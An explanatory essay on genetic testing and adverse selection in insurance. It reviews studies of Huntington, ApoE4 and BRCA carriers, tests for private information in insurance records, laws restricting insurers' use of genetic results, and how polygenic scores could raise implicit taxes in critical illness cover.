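Carriers may also have believed that no insurer would accept them. The application forms suggest they were wrong, but fear of genetic discrimination was high in these families. Someone who expects to be turned down has no reason to fill in the form, and may prefer not to draw an insurer's attention to her family. Oster and her co-authors didn't have the data to tell these explanations apart.

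The policies were also less useful than you would expect from the load. A typical policy paid for one to five years of care, far less than Huntington patients need, and its daily maximum was below the price of a day in a nursing home. A carrier of the Huntington mutation could therefore make a large expected profit on the policy and still face most of the cost of her illness. Taylor and his co-authors add that, more generally, many people can't afford the premiums, and most don't understand what long-term care costs, especially the burden on relatives who provide it.

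Finally, people may need time to act. Oster and her co-authors found higher insurance ownership when they looked only at visits after a person had first reported the test, which suggests that some carriers took a year or more to buy. If people respond slowly, an insurer has more time to adjust its prices.

Three quarters of the untested group did not buy the policy, even though its expected payout was more than twice the premiums. Many of them may have underestimated their risk. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found such underestimates when they asked at-risk people about their chances.

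### A gene that only raises the odds

Most genetic results leave much more doubt than a Huntington test. One copy of ApoE4, the variant that Pat Reilly carried, multiplies a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease by two to three, and two copies multiply it by about fifteen or more. Some carriers never develop the disease, and some people without the variant do. But about 15 per cent of people carry ApoE4, while Huntington disease affects roughly 1 in 10,000, so insurers have much more reason to worry about how ApoE4 carriers behave.

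In *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005) followed 148 healthy people who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. All had volunteered for REVEAL, a trial that randomised who would learn their gene variants. Genetic counsellors estimated lifetime risk for 46 people from sex and family history alone, and these estimates ranged from 18 to 29 per cent. The other 102 also learned their variants, and their estimates ranged from 13 to 57 per cent. Forty-eight of them had the ApoE4 variant and 54 did not.

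The main doubt about the Huntington data is that people who took the test in PHAROS might have been more cautious than those who didn't. REVEAL avoided this problem because everyone in it was willing to be tested, and randomisation decided who learned their result.

| What participants learned | Number of people | Share who changed their long-term care cover within a year | Approximate number who did |
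|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from sex and family history only | 46 | 4% | 2 |
| No ApoE4 | 54 | 2% | 1 |
| ApoE4 | 48 | 17% | 8 |

After adjusting for age, sex, education, existing cover and other factors, Zick and her co-authors reported that the odds of changing cover were 5.76 times as high for people who learned they had ApoE4 as for people who learned nothing about their genes. In plain percentages, 17 per cent of the first group changed their cover, about four times the 4 per cent in the second. None of the people without ApoE4 had cut back their cover, and the share of all participants with long-term care insurance rose from 20 to 27 per cent over the year.

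The result is fragile because only about eleven people made any change. The p-value was 0.0511. Zick and her co-authors also recalculated the result on 10,000 random redraws of their sample, a method known as bootstrapping, and got an estimate of 1.75 with an interval from −1.42 to 19.8. They call the estimate an odds ratio, but the interval includes negative values, which an odds ratio can't take. Since 1.75 is also the natural logarithm of 5.76, the figures are almost certainly logarithms. On that scale zero means no effect, and the interval includes zero. Zick and her co-authors accordingly describe their result as only suggestive.

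A second REVEAL trial produced clearer results. Taylor and his co-authors analysed 253 participants with an average age of about 58, all of whom learned their variants. Among people with ApoE4, 23.7 per cent increased their long-term care cover or planned to, compared with 8.7 per cent of those with the most common pair of variants. The odds ratio was 2.31, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 4.81. This time the interval narrowly excludes 1, the value for no effect.

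The second trial counted people who only planned to change their cover, and some of them probably never did. In the first trial, the people who said they were thinking about a change were not always the ones who made it. After Zick and her co-authors adjusted for other differences, ApoE4 had a clear effect on making a change but not on thinking about one. The second trial also had no uninformed group for comparison. People with a variant that lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease were somewhat more likely to change their cover (14.9 per cent) than those with the common pair, but the group was too small to tell whether this was more than chance.

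Taylor and his co-authors also followed about 2,000 older people in North Carolina to check how well ApoE4 predicts the use of care. They estimated that 12.7 per cent of those with ApoE4 moved into a nursing home, compared with 10.1 per cent of those with the common pair. This gap is much smaller than the gap in the decision to insure. The samples differ, since everyone in REVEAL had a close relative with Alzheimer's disease and so had seen what it involves. Still, the comparison suggests that some people reacted more strongly to the gene than its effect on nursing home entry justified.

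An insurer loses money on an extra customer only if her expected claims exceed her premium, and a worried customer with a slightly higher risk may not cost much more than an average one. But Alzheimer's disease costs more than the number of people who enter a nursing home suggests. Zick and her co-authors cite industry data showing that it causes the longest and most expensive claims.

### Why the kind of insurance matters

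The first REVEAL trial also covered health, life and disability insurance, and Zick and her co-authors found no significant differences in how many people changed their coverage. They had reasons to expect this. Most Americans with health insurance get it through an employer, without any assessment of their individual risk. Disability insurance would do little for people with a disease of old age. Most people who develop Alzheimer's disease have already raised their children and paid off the mortgage, so their families depend less on a life insurance payout. A year is also a short time for people to rearrange their finances.

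A positive test can even reduce the demand for life insurance. Suppose a woman learns that her chance of dying during the term of a policy is 3 per cent instead of 2, and expects illness to cut her income from $60,000 to $40,000. Each dollar of cover is 50 per cent more likely to pay out. But if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption in economics, each dollar she spends on premiums is also worth 50 per cent more to her. The two changes cancel out, and she has no reason to buy more cover than before. If she expected her income to fall further, she would buy less.

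Long-term care insurance is simpler because a carrier of the Huntington mutation pays most of the premiums while she is healthy and can still earn a normal income. Life insurance is further complicated in Huntington families because, as Oster and her co-authors point out, many people get it through their job, and those who become disabled often lose the job. For these reasons, the researchers left life insurance to later work. If carriers owned no more life insurance than other people, that would not show that they had ignored their test results.

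Mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes seem to offer a better test of life insurance because they raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, which can kill women while their children are young. Armstrong, Weber and colleagues (2003), in *Life Insurance and Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, studied adverse selection, discrimination and the decision to be tested among 636 women who attended a university clinic between 1995 and 2000. Cathleen Zick had led an earlier study of the same question. In their Alzheimer's paper, Zick and colleagues described the two BRCA studies' results as mixed.

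*Genetics and Insurance*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, reports that Zick's work on BRCA suggested that women relied more on their family history than on their test results when deciding whether to buy life insurance. Similarly, in the Huntington data, family history alone was associated with a large increase in insurance ownership. Life insurers have long asked about family history, so a woman who buys a policy because her mother had breast cancer may be acting on something her insurer already knows and can include in the price. But the long-term care insurers in Oster and her co-authors' study did not ask, so family history, like test results, was private information.

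*Adverse Selection in Term Life Insurance Purchasing*, by Hershey, Pauly, Asch and their co-authors, used a simulation to estimate how much BRCA testing could cost life insurers. It modelled twelve groups of women who differed in age and family history, each holding a policy that could be renewed every year for 20 years. In the model, women may take the test at some point. Those who test positive can then buy more cover, and those who test negative can let their policies lapse. The insurer resets its premiums each year to match expected claims, and the two groups may respond differently when premiums rise. Under assumptions about these responses that the researchers considered realistic, adverse selection was a manageable problem. But a simulation can't show whether women respond this way, and the two studies in which researchers asked them did not settle the matter.

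## What insurance records show about private information

Few people take genetic tests, so studies of how they use the results are small. But insurers have records of many thousands of customers, showing how much cover each bought and whether she later claimed. The records don't show what she knew about her own risk, but economists can look for signs of it. If people with more cover later have more losses than the insurer's information would predict, some of them may have known something the insurer did not.

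### Testing for a correlation

Chiappori and Salanie (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, turned this idea into a simple and general test. ("Asymmetric information" is the economists' term for one side knowing more than the other.) The *positive-correlation test* checks whether people with more cover have more losses, among people the insurer treats alike. It uses two equations, one for the purchase and one for the loss:

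cover = 1 if a·X + ε > 0, and 0 otherwise

loss = 1 if b·X + η > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here X is everything the insurer uses to set its terms, such as a driver's age and type of car, and a and b are weights the researcher estimates from the data. ε and η stand for everything else that affects whether someone buys cover and whether she has a loss. The researcher usually assumes that both follow a bell curve and estimates the correlation between them, ρ. A positive ρ means that people who were more likely to buy cover than others with the same X were also more likely to have a loss.

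The result can be badly wrong if the researcher doesn't hold X fixed. For example, an insurer might have 100 young drivers, of whom one in five will have an accident, and 100 older drivers, of whom one in twenty will. Suppose 30 of the young drivers and 70 of the older ones buy full cover, and within each age group the buyers are as safe as everyone else. Overall, 9.5 per cent of the buyers have an accident, against 15.5 per cent of the others. A researcher who ignored age would think that safer drivers choose more cover, although nobody has any private information.

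The researcher also has to count losses the same way for both groups. A driver with full cover will report a dented door, while a driver insured only for damage to others probably won't. If the researcher counted every claim, the first driver would look more dangerous only because her policy covered more.

Even a carefully measured positive ρ could come from selection, in which private knowledge of η raises ε, or from moral hazard, in which having cover raises η. The same was true of the gap in nursing home entries in the invented town. Economists therefore treated a positive correlation as necessary but not sufficient evidence of adverse selection. Many of them concluded that no correlation meant no adverse selection, but evidence from long-term care insurance later undermined that conclusion.

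### Cars, annuities and life insurance

Chiappori and Salanie applied their test to French car insurance claims from about 1990. They found no correlation between cover and accidents after holding the insurers' information fixed. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues later showed in *Asymmetric information in insurance* that theory predicts a positive correlation in a wider range of markets than economists had thought, and they found one in a French dataset.

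Results for car insurance can also depend on how the researcher measures cover. Using Danish data, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found a statistically significant correlation when they measured cover relative to the premium, but not when they measured it as an amount of money (*The Importance of the Choice of Test*).

Unlike a life insurer, an annuity seller loses money on people who live a long time, because the buyer pays a lump sum and receives an income until she dies. In *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, Finkelstein and Poterba (2004) compared the death rates of people who had bought different kinds of annuity, using data on every annuity that one large British insurer had sold since the early 1980s.

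Annuities differ in when they pay. Suppose one pays £1,000 every year, while another pays £700 in the first year and £50 more each year after that. Ignoring interest, the first pays more in total to someone who lives for five years (£5,000 against £4,000), but the second pays more to someone who lives for twenty (£23,500 against £20,000). A buyer who privately expects a long life should therefore prefer the rising payments. Some annuities also pay the buyer's estate if she dies early, which is worth most to buyers who doubt they will live long.

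Finkelstein and Poterba found that death rates varied systematically with both of these features, which is consistent with buyers having private information about how long they would live. Moral hazard is a less likely explanation here than in car insurance, because few people can do much to prolong their lives to collect more income. Buyers of large and small annuities had similar death rates, so a test of annuity size alone would have missed the selection in this market.

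In *An Empirical Examination of Information Barriers to Trade in Insurance*, Cawley and Philipson (1999) studied American life insurance using unusually complete data on how likely people thought they were to die, whether they did die, how much life insurance they had and what they paid for it. The price of insurance was almost unrelated to how risky people thought they were. Larger policies also cost less per dollar of cover, whereas Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts that they should cost more because they attract high-risk customers.

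Cawley and Philipson suggested that life insurers may know the cost of covering a customer better than she does. Part of their evidence is that larger policies cost less per dollar of coverage. This is less decisive than it looks, because insurers pay for paperwork and medical checks whatever the size of the policy. These fixed costs would make larger policies cheaper per dollar even if some customers did have private information.

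In *The life insurance market*, He (2009) reached a different conclusion by looking at when people bought their policies. She followed people for twelve years after a base year, holding the insurers' risk classification fixed. Those who died in that time were 19 per cent more likely to have taken up life insurance in the base year than those who survived. If 10 per cent of the survivors had bought a policy, for example, about 12 per cent of those who died would have done so. She argued that a survey of everyone who holds a policy at one moment misses many of the riskiest buyers because they have already died. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, notes that her result holds only in some versions of her analysis.

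### Buyers who expect to need care, and buyers who are careful

Researchers who have only an insurer's records must guess what customers know. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, used a 1995 survey that asked older Americans to estimate, from 0 to 100, their chance of moving to a nursing home in the next five years. They then looked at who had long-term care insurance in 1995 and who entered a nursing home by 2000.

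The main analysis covered 5,072 people with an average age of 78. About 11 per cent had insurance, and 16 per cent entered a nursing home. On average, people put their chance of entering one at 18 per cent, which was close to the actual rate. Many individual answers were crude, however, with almost half of people saying zero and another 14 per cent saying 50 per cent.

To hold the insurers' information fixed, Finkelstein and McGarry used the statistical model that many insurers used to predict nursing home use from age, sex and health. The model predicted much better than people did themselves. People were 4 percentage points more likely to enter a home when the model's prediction was 10 points higher, but only 0.9 points more likely when their own forecast was 10 points higher. People still had information that the model lacked. Among people with the same model prediction, those whose own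 forecast was 10 points higher were 0.4 points more likely to enter a home and 1 point more likely to have insurance.

People therefore had private information and seemed to act on it, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. The theory also predicts that insured people will enter nursing homes more often than uninsured people with the same industry prediction, but they entered slightly less often, by 2.1 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The estimated ρ was −0.047, with a p-value of 0.25. Finkelstein and McGarry found no positive correlation in the records of a large long-term care insurer either.

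They explained the puzzle by pointing out that people also buy insurance because they are cautious or have savings to protect, and such people may need less care than the insurer expects. When cautious, lower-risk people buy more cover, this is called *advantageous selection*, and it can cancel out adverse selection. Suppose an insurer expects 16 in every 100 people in a group to enter a nursing home. Fifty of its customers bought a policy because they privately knew their chance was 22 per cent, and another fifty, whose chance is only 10 per cent, bought one because they are cautious. On average, eleven of the first fifty and five of the second will enter a home. This matches the 16 in 100 the insurer expected, so its records don't show that half of its customers knew they were high risk.

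Finkelstein and McGarry identified careful people by whether they got preventive care, such as flu shots and cancer screening, and whether they always wore a seat belt. They also compared richer and poorer people, because Medicaid pays for long-term care only after people have used up nearly all their money, which makes private insurance more useful to people with savings. The table gives differences in percentage points between people with the same industry prediction.

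| Comparison | Difference in owning insurance | Difference in entering a nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast 10 points higher | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Richest quarter rather than poorest | +13.1 | −3.8 |
| All recommended preventive care rather than none | +5.2 | −5.4 |
| Always wears a seat belt rather than not | +4.8 | −3.1 |

The last three rows fit the explanation, but the results depend on which factors the researchers control for. In a second analysis, Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything they could find on insurers' application forms, including more than 35 details of people's health. The differences in nursing home use then shrank to less than 2 points and were no longer statistically significant. Insurers probably don't use all these details to set prices, so the first analysis may be closer to how the market works. Still, the evidence that people had private information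 is stronger than the evidence that caution hides it.

Advantageous selection can hide private information in this way only if insurers also charge more than they expect to pay out, according to a theoretical result by Chiappori and colleagues that Finkelstein and McGarry cite. Long-term care insurance meets this condition for ordinary buyers.

Cautious people tend to live longer, which lowers a life insurer's costs but raises an annuity company's. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that this may explain why people with annuities and people with life insurance both tend to live longer than the general population. Wu and Gan support this suggestion for life insurance in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information in Life Insurance Markets* (2023). They found that people had private information about when they would die, but that differences in how much they wanted insurance offset its effect.

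### The people insurers refuse

Hendren offers another explanation for the missing correlation. Insurers refuse to sell to many people at any price, and those people might be the ones with the most private information. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest American health insurers rejected one in seven applications from people who applied on their own instead of through an employer. Long-term care insurers would reject between 12 and 23 per cent of 65-year-olds because of their health conditions.

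The people whom long-term care insurers would reject are mostly far from certain to need care. In Hendren's data, only 22.5 per cent of them entered a nursing home within five years. An insurer could charge them more instead of rejecting them, but whatever the price, those who accepted might be the ones with the worst prospects. Someone who has had a stroke knows things about her future that an insurer can't easily check, such as whether her children will look after her and whether she will keep up her physiotherapy.

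Hendren measures how serious this problem is with an *implicit tax*, the extra price a buyer must pay to be pooled with everyone riskier. In a simple example, a contract pays one dollar to each buyer who has a loss and collects a premium only from those who don't. If everyone had a 20 per cent risk, four people would avoid the loss for each one who suffered it, and those four could fund her dollar with 25 cents each. In general, the fair premium for a person with risk p equals her odds of a loss, p/(1 − p).

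If this contract appeals to her, it will also appeal to everyone with a higher risk. As in Hendren's condition for a market's collapse, the insurer then has to charge E/(1 − E), where E is the average risk of everyone whose risk is p or more. Relative to her own fair price, the price she faces is

T(p) = [E / (1 − E)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

The implicit tax is the lowest value of T(p) − 1 across risk levels below 1. Hendren uses the lowest value because a market can exist if anyone is willing to pay her share of the extra cost.

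For example, 100 people might look the same to an insurer even though fifty have a 20 per cent risk of a loss, forty have a 50 per cent risk, and ten know they are certain to have one.

| People | Own risk | Fair premium | Average risk at this level or above | Premium needed | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | $0.25 | 40% | $0.67 | 167% |
| 40 | 50% | $1.00 | 60% | $1.50 | 50% |

The table leaves out the ten people who are certain to have the loss, because they have no risk to insure and would pay no markup. The implicit tax is therefore 50 per cent. Hendren calculates that a person with a fairly ordinary dislike of risk, whose spending would fall by a tenth after the loss, would pay a markup of up to 37 per cent. If everyone in the example were like that, the insurer would sell nothing, and ninety people with a real risk would go without cover because of the other ten. If only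 one person were certain to have the loss, instead of ten, the implicit tax would fall to about 5 per cent and the insurer could sell some cover.

### Measuring private information without sales

Hendren estimated the implicit tax by comparing people's forecasts in the Health and Retirement Study, which Finkelstein and McGarry had also used, with what happened to them later, so he didn't need to know who had bought insurance. He identified the people insurers would reject from the insurers' confidential guidelines, supplemented by interviews with staff. Long-term care insurers, for example, would refuse anyone who had had a stroke, needed help with daily activities or was over 80.

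Survey answers only roughly reflect what people believe, so he allowed for random errors and for the habit of answering 0, 50 or 100. He also assumed that people's true beliefs were right on average. The table gives his estimates of the implicit tax, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Insurance | People insurers would reject | People insurers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82.7% (66 to 105) | 16.3% (0 to 36) |
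| Disability | 66.1% (52 to 82) | 6.9% (0 to 84) |
| Life | 42.8% (8 to 78) | 35.0% (0 to 70) |

The case is strongest for long-term care, where the two groups clearly differ and Hendren infers from work by Brown and Finkelstein that most 65-year-olds would not pay a markup above 60 per cent. For disability insurance, earlier estimates of the markup people would pay range from 46 to 109 per cent, so a tax of 66 per cent might not deter everyone, though Hendren thinks those estimates are too high. For life insurance, the two groups' estimates are too close and too imprecise to tell apart.

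The age limit provides a further check. Among people with none of the health conditions that lead to rejection, forecasts did little to predict who would enter a nursing home until about age 80, which is also when insurers stop selling to anyone. The estimates for each single year of age are imprecise, but it is hard to explain why the two ages match unless insurers were responding to private information.

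Hendren concludes that healthy people have similar risks, while sick people differ in ways an insurer can't observe. This would also explain why annuity companies don't reject people. Their most expensive customers are those who live exceptionally long, but a healthy person can't know that she will be one of them. People who know they are ill may not buy annuities, which raises the average cost of those who do but doesn't stop companies from selling them.

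Hendren disagrees with Finkelstein and McGarry about why long-term care insurers' customers are no riskier than other people. He found no clear sign of private information among people insurers would accept, so he thinks insurers have already kept adverse selection out, leaving none for cautious buyers to offset. He warns that sick people may own less insurance because insurers refuse them, not because they want it less.

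Finkelstein and McGarry had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated their test on about 1,500 wealthier people without the health problems that often lead to refusal, and found that the insured were less likely than the uninsured to enter a nursing home. People's forecasts predicted both purchase and nursing home use about as well in this group as in the full sample, though some of the results were no longer statistically significant. But they excluded people mainly for difficulties with daily activities, the use of aids such as wheelchairs, and cognitive impairment. Hendren also counted past strokes and being over 80 as grounds for rejection, and the average age in the sample was 78. Some of the private information in Finkelstein and McGarry's smaller group may therefore have belonged to people who could not have bought a policy. Both explanations could be partly right, since insurers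 could reject the people at highest risk while caution offsets the effect of any remaining private information.

### What a missing correlation can tell an insurer

A finding of no correlation is useful to an insurer if it is precise enough. In Finkelstein and McGarry's main comparison, the margin of error allows for insured people being anywhere from about 5 percentage points less likely to about 1 point more likely than uninsured people to enter a nursing home. Any extra risk among buyers was therefore probably small compared with the 16 per cent of the whole sample who entered one. An insurer with customers like these has little reason to fear that selection will set off a death spiral at its current prices.

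An average over thousands of people can't reveal strong selection in a very small group. Huntington disease is so rare that a random sample of 5,072 people would include, on average, about 0.5 people with it. Even if every carrier bought the largest policy available, the sample would probably not show it. The same result would be much less reassuring if a test for a common condition became cheap.

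A market can work badly even when this correlation is missing. In the example with 22 and 10 per cent risks, both groups of customers pay the same premium although one costs more than twice as much to insure. The cautious customers pay too much and may buy less cover than they would at a fair price. Finkelstein and McGarry therefore propose a different test, looking for any fact that insurers don't use to set prices but that predicts both who buys cover and who has a loss. Seat belt use is one such fact in long-term care insurance, and wealth might be one for annuities. This test can detect private information even when its effects on the average customer cancel out.

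Finally, the result holds only under insurers' current terms. By Hendren's estimates, long-term care insurers have few adversely selected customers because they turn away the applicants most likely to select against them. If a law made insurers accept those applicants, a correlation absent from today's records could appear.

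## What happens when insurers may not use the results

Insurers limit adverse selection by asking applicants about their health and turning some away. Many governments now bar insurers from asking about genetic tests or using the answers. Under such a rule, a test result stays private even if the insurer would have asked for it.

### The rules in four countries

Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, summarise the law in North America. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bans American health insurers from using genetic information, and some states also ban its use in other kinds of insurance. Where a state has no such law, a long-term care insurer could start asking applicants about the Huntington test. Canada's broader Genetic Non-Discrimination Act covers insurers in general.

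The United Kingdom relies on a voluntary code between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Member companies promise never to make anyone take a genetic test. They also promise to ignore the results of predictive tests, meaning tests on people without symptoms, with one exception. If someone has taken the test for Huntington's disease and wants more than £500,000 of life insurance, the insurer may ask for the result, unless it came solely from a research study. The government's 2026 review of the code, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*, says that insurers have not applied to add another condition for over 20 years.

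The exception affects few people, because Huntington disease is rare and most policies are small. The UK government's annual report, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2025), found that 93 per cent of life insurance policies in 2023 were below the £500,000 limit. For any other condition, applicants don't have to reveal a test result, whatever the size of the policy. A woman with a BRCA mutation, for example, could apply for £5 million of cover without revealing hers.

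Australia left the matter to the industry until Parliament passed a ban for life insurance on 1 April 2026. The ban is due to take effect on 8 October, according to Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that an insurer commits a strict liability offence if it asks for or uses protected genetic information, so a prosecutor need not prove intent. Insurers may not ask whether an applicant or her relatives have had a test or been advised to have one, but they can still consider symptoms and diagnosed conditions, as Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026) reports. Insurers may also use a result that an applicant volunteers in writing if it does not count against her, according to the Australian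 Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026).

### How many informed buyers a market can bear

Oster and colleagues used their Huntington data to estimate how many well-informed buyers a long-term care insurer could serve if it had to charge everyone the same price. Their model has a single insurer, ordinary people with no private information, and high-risk people who know from a test that they will almost certainly need care.

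The researchers used the ownership rates they had found in the general population, among untested at-risk people and among known carriers to estimate how many people in each group would buy at a given price. The rates helped show how demand varied with price because each group faced a different load. The researchers also assumed that nobody would buy a policy that returned less than 60 cents on the dollar, because this made the model's price and sales roughly match the real market. In the resulting demand curves, ordinary people stop buying when the premium passes about $1,700 a year, but some high-risk people will pay up to $6,500.

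| High-risk share of the population | Most profitable premium | High-risk people who buy | Ordinary people who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,350 | 35.2% | 6.7% |
| 1% | $1,385 | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| 2.5% | $1,435 | 31.3% | 4.9% |
| 3% | $5,120 | 6.7% | 0% |

The premium rises slowly at first and then more than triples. A rough calculation from the prices at which each group stops buying shows why. If customers stop buying when they can expect back only 60 cents per dollar of premium, those prices imply that the insurer pays out about $1,000 for each year of premiums from an ordinary customer and $3,900 for each year from a high-risk one. At a premium of $1,435, it gains about $400 on the ordinary customer and loses about $2,500 on the high-risk one, so it needs six ordinary customers to cover the loss on each high-risk customer. It has about six when 2.5 per cent of the population is high-risk,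 but only five when the share reaches 3 per cent. Raising the premium a little doesn't help, because ordinary customers leave faster than high-risk ones. The insurer does better by charging high-risk customers far more and losing the ordinary ones. Oster and her co-authors weren't sure that it would stay in business with so few potential customers.

They repeated the calculation assuming that some people would accept a return as low as 40 cents on the dollar. The switch then came at a high-risk share of between 3 and 5 per cent, which they report as 5 per cent. This version predicted a higher premium and fewer sales than in the real market, so they considered it less plausible.

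Whether secrecy helps consumers depends on which side of the switch the market is on. When 2.5 per cent of people are high-risk, secrecy lets them pay $1,435 for a policy that would cost them $5,120 if the insurer knew their results. Ordinary buyers pay $85 more under secrecy, and some give up their insurance. Oster and her co-authors found that total consumer surplus, which is what people would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is higher with secrecy because high-risk people gain much more than ordinary people lose.

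Above the switch, high-risk people pay $5,120 whether or not the insurer can see their results, so keeping the results private no longer helps them. Ordinary people can't get insurance at a price they would accept, although an insurer that could identify them would charge them $1,350. Letting insurers see the results would therefore help ordinary people without making anyone worse off.

In 2009 the market seemed far from this point. Oster and her co-authors looked at four diseases that insurers asked about and that had some genetic basis: Huntington's, Parkinson's, Alzheimer's and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. They estimated that even if everyone eligible took a test, only about 0.1 per cent of the population would be high-risk in the model's sense. But they warned that better tests for Parkinson's and Alzheimer's alone could bring the share close to the switch.

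The researchers describe this forecast as much more speculative than their findings on who buys insurance. It assumes that people at risk of other diseases would behave like members of Huntington families, and the demand curves are based on very few observations. The switch is probably so abrupt because the model has only two levels of risk. In the earlier example, where costs were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the market shrank step by step.

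The 0.1 per cent figure also leaves out people who learn only that their risk is somewhat above average, such as the many carriers of ApoE4, because the model does not account for them.

### Scores for common diseases

Most common diseases depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A *polygenic index* adds up the effects of a million or more variants to estimate a person's risk. Companies already sell disease assessments based on these indexes, often for less than $150.

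In the May 2026 version of their paper, Azevedo and his co-authors estimate how much adverse selection these scores could cause in critical illness insurance. This insurance pays a lump sum when the customer is diagnosed with a listed disease, most often cancer, and as many as 100 million people worldwide are covered by it. The researchers used genetic and health data on 446,570 of the about 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank. They included only people of European ancestry because good scores are not yet readily available for other groups.

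The researchers assumed that everyone buys a policy at 35 and keeps it until 65. For each disease, they estimated people's risk from facts an insurer could use, such as smoking, weight and family history. People whose estimated risk was between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average formed the standard class, in which everyone pays the same price. The researchers then added the genetic score, which only the customer knows, and measured how much risk varied within that class.

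They also had to estimate what future scores would reveal. Today's scores are imprecise because researchers can only estimate each variant's effect from a limited sample. Azevedo and colleagues therefore treat today's score as a better future score plus random noise. If today's score explains a share R²c of the variation in people's susceptibility to a disease, and the future score will explain R²f, then the share of today's score that is noise is

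1 − R²c / R²f

For prostate cancer, today's score explains 9.9 per cent. The researchers expect a future score to explain at least 18 per cent, based on studies of measured variants, and at most 57 per cent, based on comparisons of identical and non-identical twins. Noise would make up 45 per cent of today's score under the lower estimate and 83 per cent under the upper. The upper estimate assumes that identical twins are more alike than non-identical twins only because they share more genes.

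### The prostate cancer example

Suppose a policy pays $100,000 if a man is diagnosed with prostate cancer by 65. Men in the standard class have an average risk of 5.2 per cent. The table shows how much their individual risks vary once they know more than the insurer. A man at the 20th percentile has a higher risk than 20 per cent of the class.

| What the men know | Risk at the 20th percentile | Risk at the 80th percentile | Implicit tax |
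|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the insurer knows | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6% |
| Today's genetic score as well | 2.1% | 7.7% | 60% |
| A future score, lower estimate | 1.2% | 8.2% | 87% |
| A future score, upper estimate | about 0% | 5.6% | 427% |

The last column gives the lowest value of Hendren's implicit tax up to the 80th percentile of risk. The market can cover the riskiest fifth or more of the class only if some buyer would accept a markup at least this large.

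With today's score, a man at the 80th percentile has a 7.7 per cent risk, so his policy costs an insurer about $7,700 in expected claims. The men above him have an average risk of nearly 12 per cent, so an insurer that covered him along with them would need to charge almost $12,000. The implicit tax is 60 per cent, slightly more than the percentage difference between these two prices, because Hendren's formula compares odds instead of probabilities.

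Under the upper estimate, risk at the 80th percentile falls to 5.6 per cent because a very accurate score assigns more of the total risk to fewer men. Most men learn that their risk is very low, but a man at the 95th percentile learns that his is 31.4 per cent.

Hendren's estimates, by comparison, were at most 35 per cent for people insurers would accept and at least 43 per cent for those they would reject. So if every man knew his current score, insurance against prostate cancer alone would already be in the range of markets that insurers avoid.

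### Results for other diseases and ordinary policies

Prostate cancer is one of the worst cases among the seven diseases in the study. With today's scores, the implicit tax is 18 per cent for coronary artery disease, 27 per cent for colorectal cancer and 37 per cent for breast cancer. The tax depends mostly on how much a score adds to what the insurer already knows. Insurers can predict heart disease fairly well from other information, and today's score explains only one more percentage point of the variation, compared with about eight for prostate cancer. Alzheimer's disease has the highest implicit tax, at 118 per cent, partly because so few people develop it before 65 that small differences in risk are proportionally very large.

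However, insurers usually cover many diseases in one policy, and a typical critical illness policy covers 20 to 50 conditions. Azevedo and his co-authors modelled something closer to this by combining the diseases into one policy for men and another for women. A person's scores for different diseases are largely unrelated, so someone with a bad score for one disease may have a good score for another.

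| Policy covering several diseases | Today's scores | Future scores, lower estimate | Future scores, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Women | 27% | 46% | 146% |

With today's scores, these implicit taxes are within the range of working markets, but with future scores they would not be. Both results are for a market in which every customer knows their scores. If only half knew them, the implicit tax on single-disease policies would still be very high with future scores. The tax on combined policies would fall just below Hendren's range for rejected groups if the scores' accuracy matched the lower estimate, but would stay within that range if it matched the upper one. If only a tenth knew their scores, there would be little adverse selection however accurate the scores became.

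The implicit tax doesn't show how much people are willing to pay, so the researchers also built a market model using American survey data on heart disease and attitudes to risk. They set it up so that 30 per cent of people bought insurance when nobody had a score. That share fell to 21.4 per cent when everyone knew their current score, and to zero when everyone knew their future score, under both estimates of how accurate future scores would be.

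That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the model's consumers lose relatively little when the market disappears. Azevedo and colleagues explain in the online appendix that their model needed a fixed cost of 26 cents per dollar of cover to match the British market. This cost is about as much as the average expected claim. Many of the model's buyers were therefore only slightly better off with insurance than without it, so a small amount of adverse selection was enough to drive them out.

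The study measures what people could know and assumes that they use this knowledge sensibly, but people in the Huntington and Alzheimer's studies did not always do so. It also doesn't predict when scores will reach either level of accuracy. The market appears healthy for now, since every American critical illness insurer that responded to a recent survey reported claims at or below the level it expected.

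### Why rare mutations have smaller effects

Before these scores existed, actuaries had modelled what would happen if critical illness insurers couldn't use genetic test results. Azevedo and his co-authors cite several such studies, published between 2006 and 2010 by Angus Macdonald, Pradip Tapadar and others. The studies used simulated data and tables of illness and death rates. Most looked at mutations in a single gene or at a handful of variants, and they often concluded that tests were unlikely to cause much adverse selection.

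Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 5 per cent risk of a disease, so an insurer expects 50 claims. If one of them carries a mutation that raises her risk to 55 per cent, the insurer expects 50.5 claims and has to raise its price by only 1 per cent. Even if she buys five times as much cover as anyone else, the price per unit rises by only about 5 per cent, so the other customers have little reason to leave.

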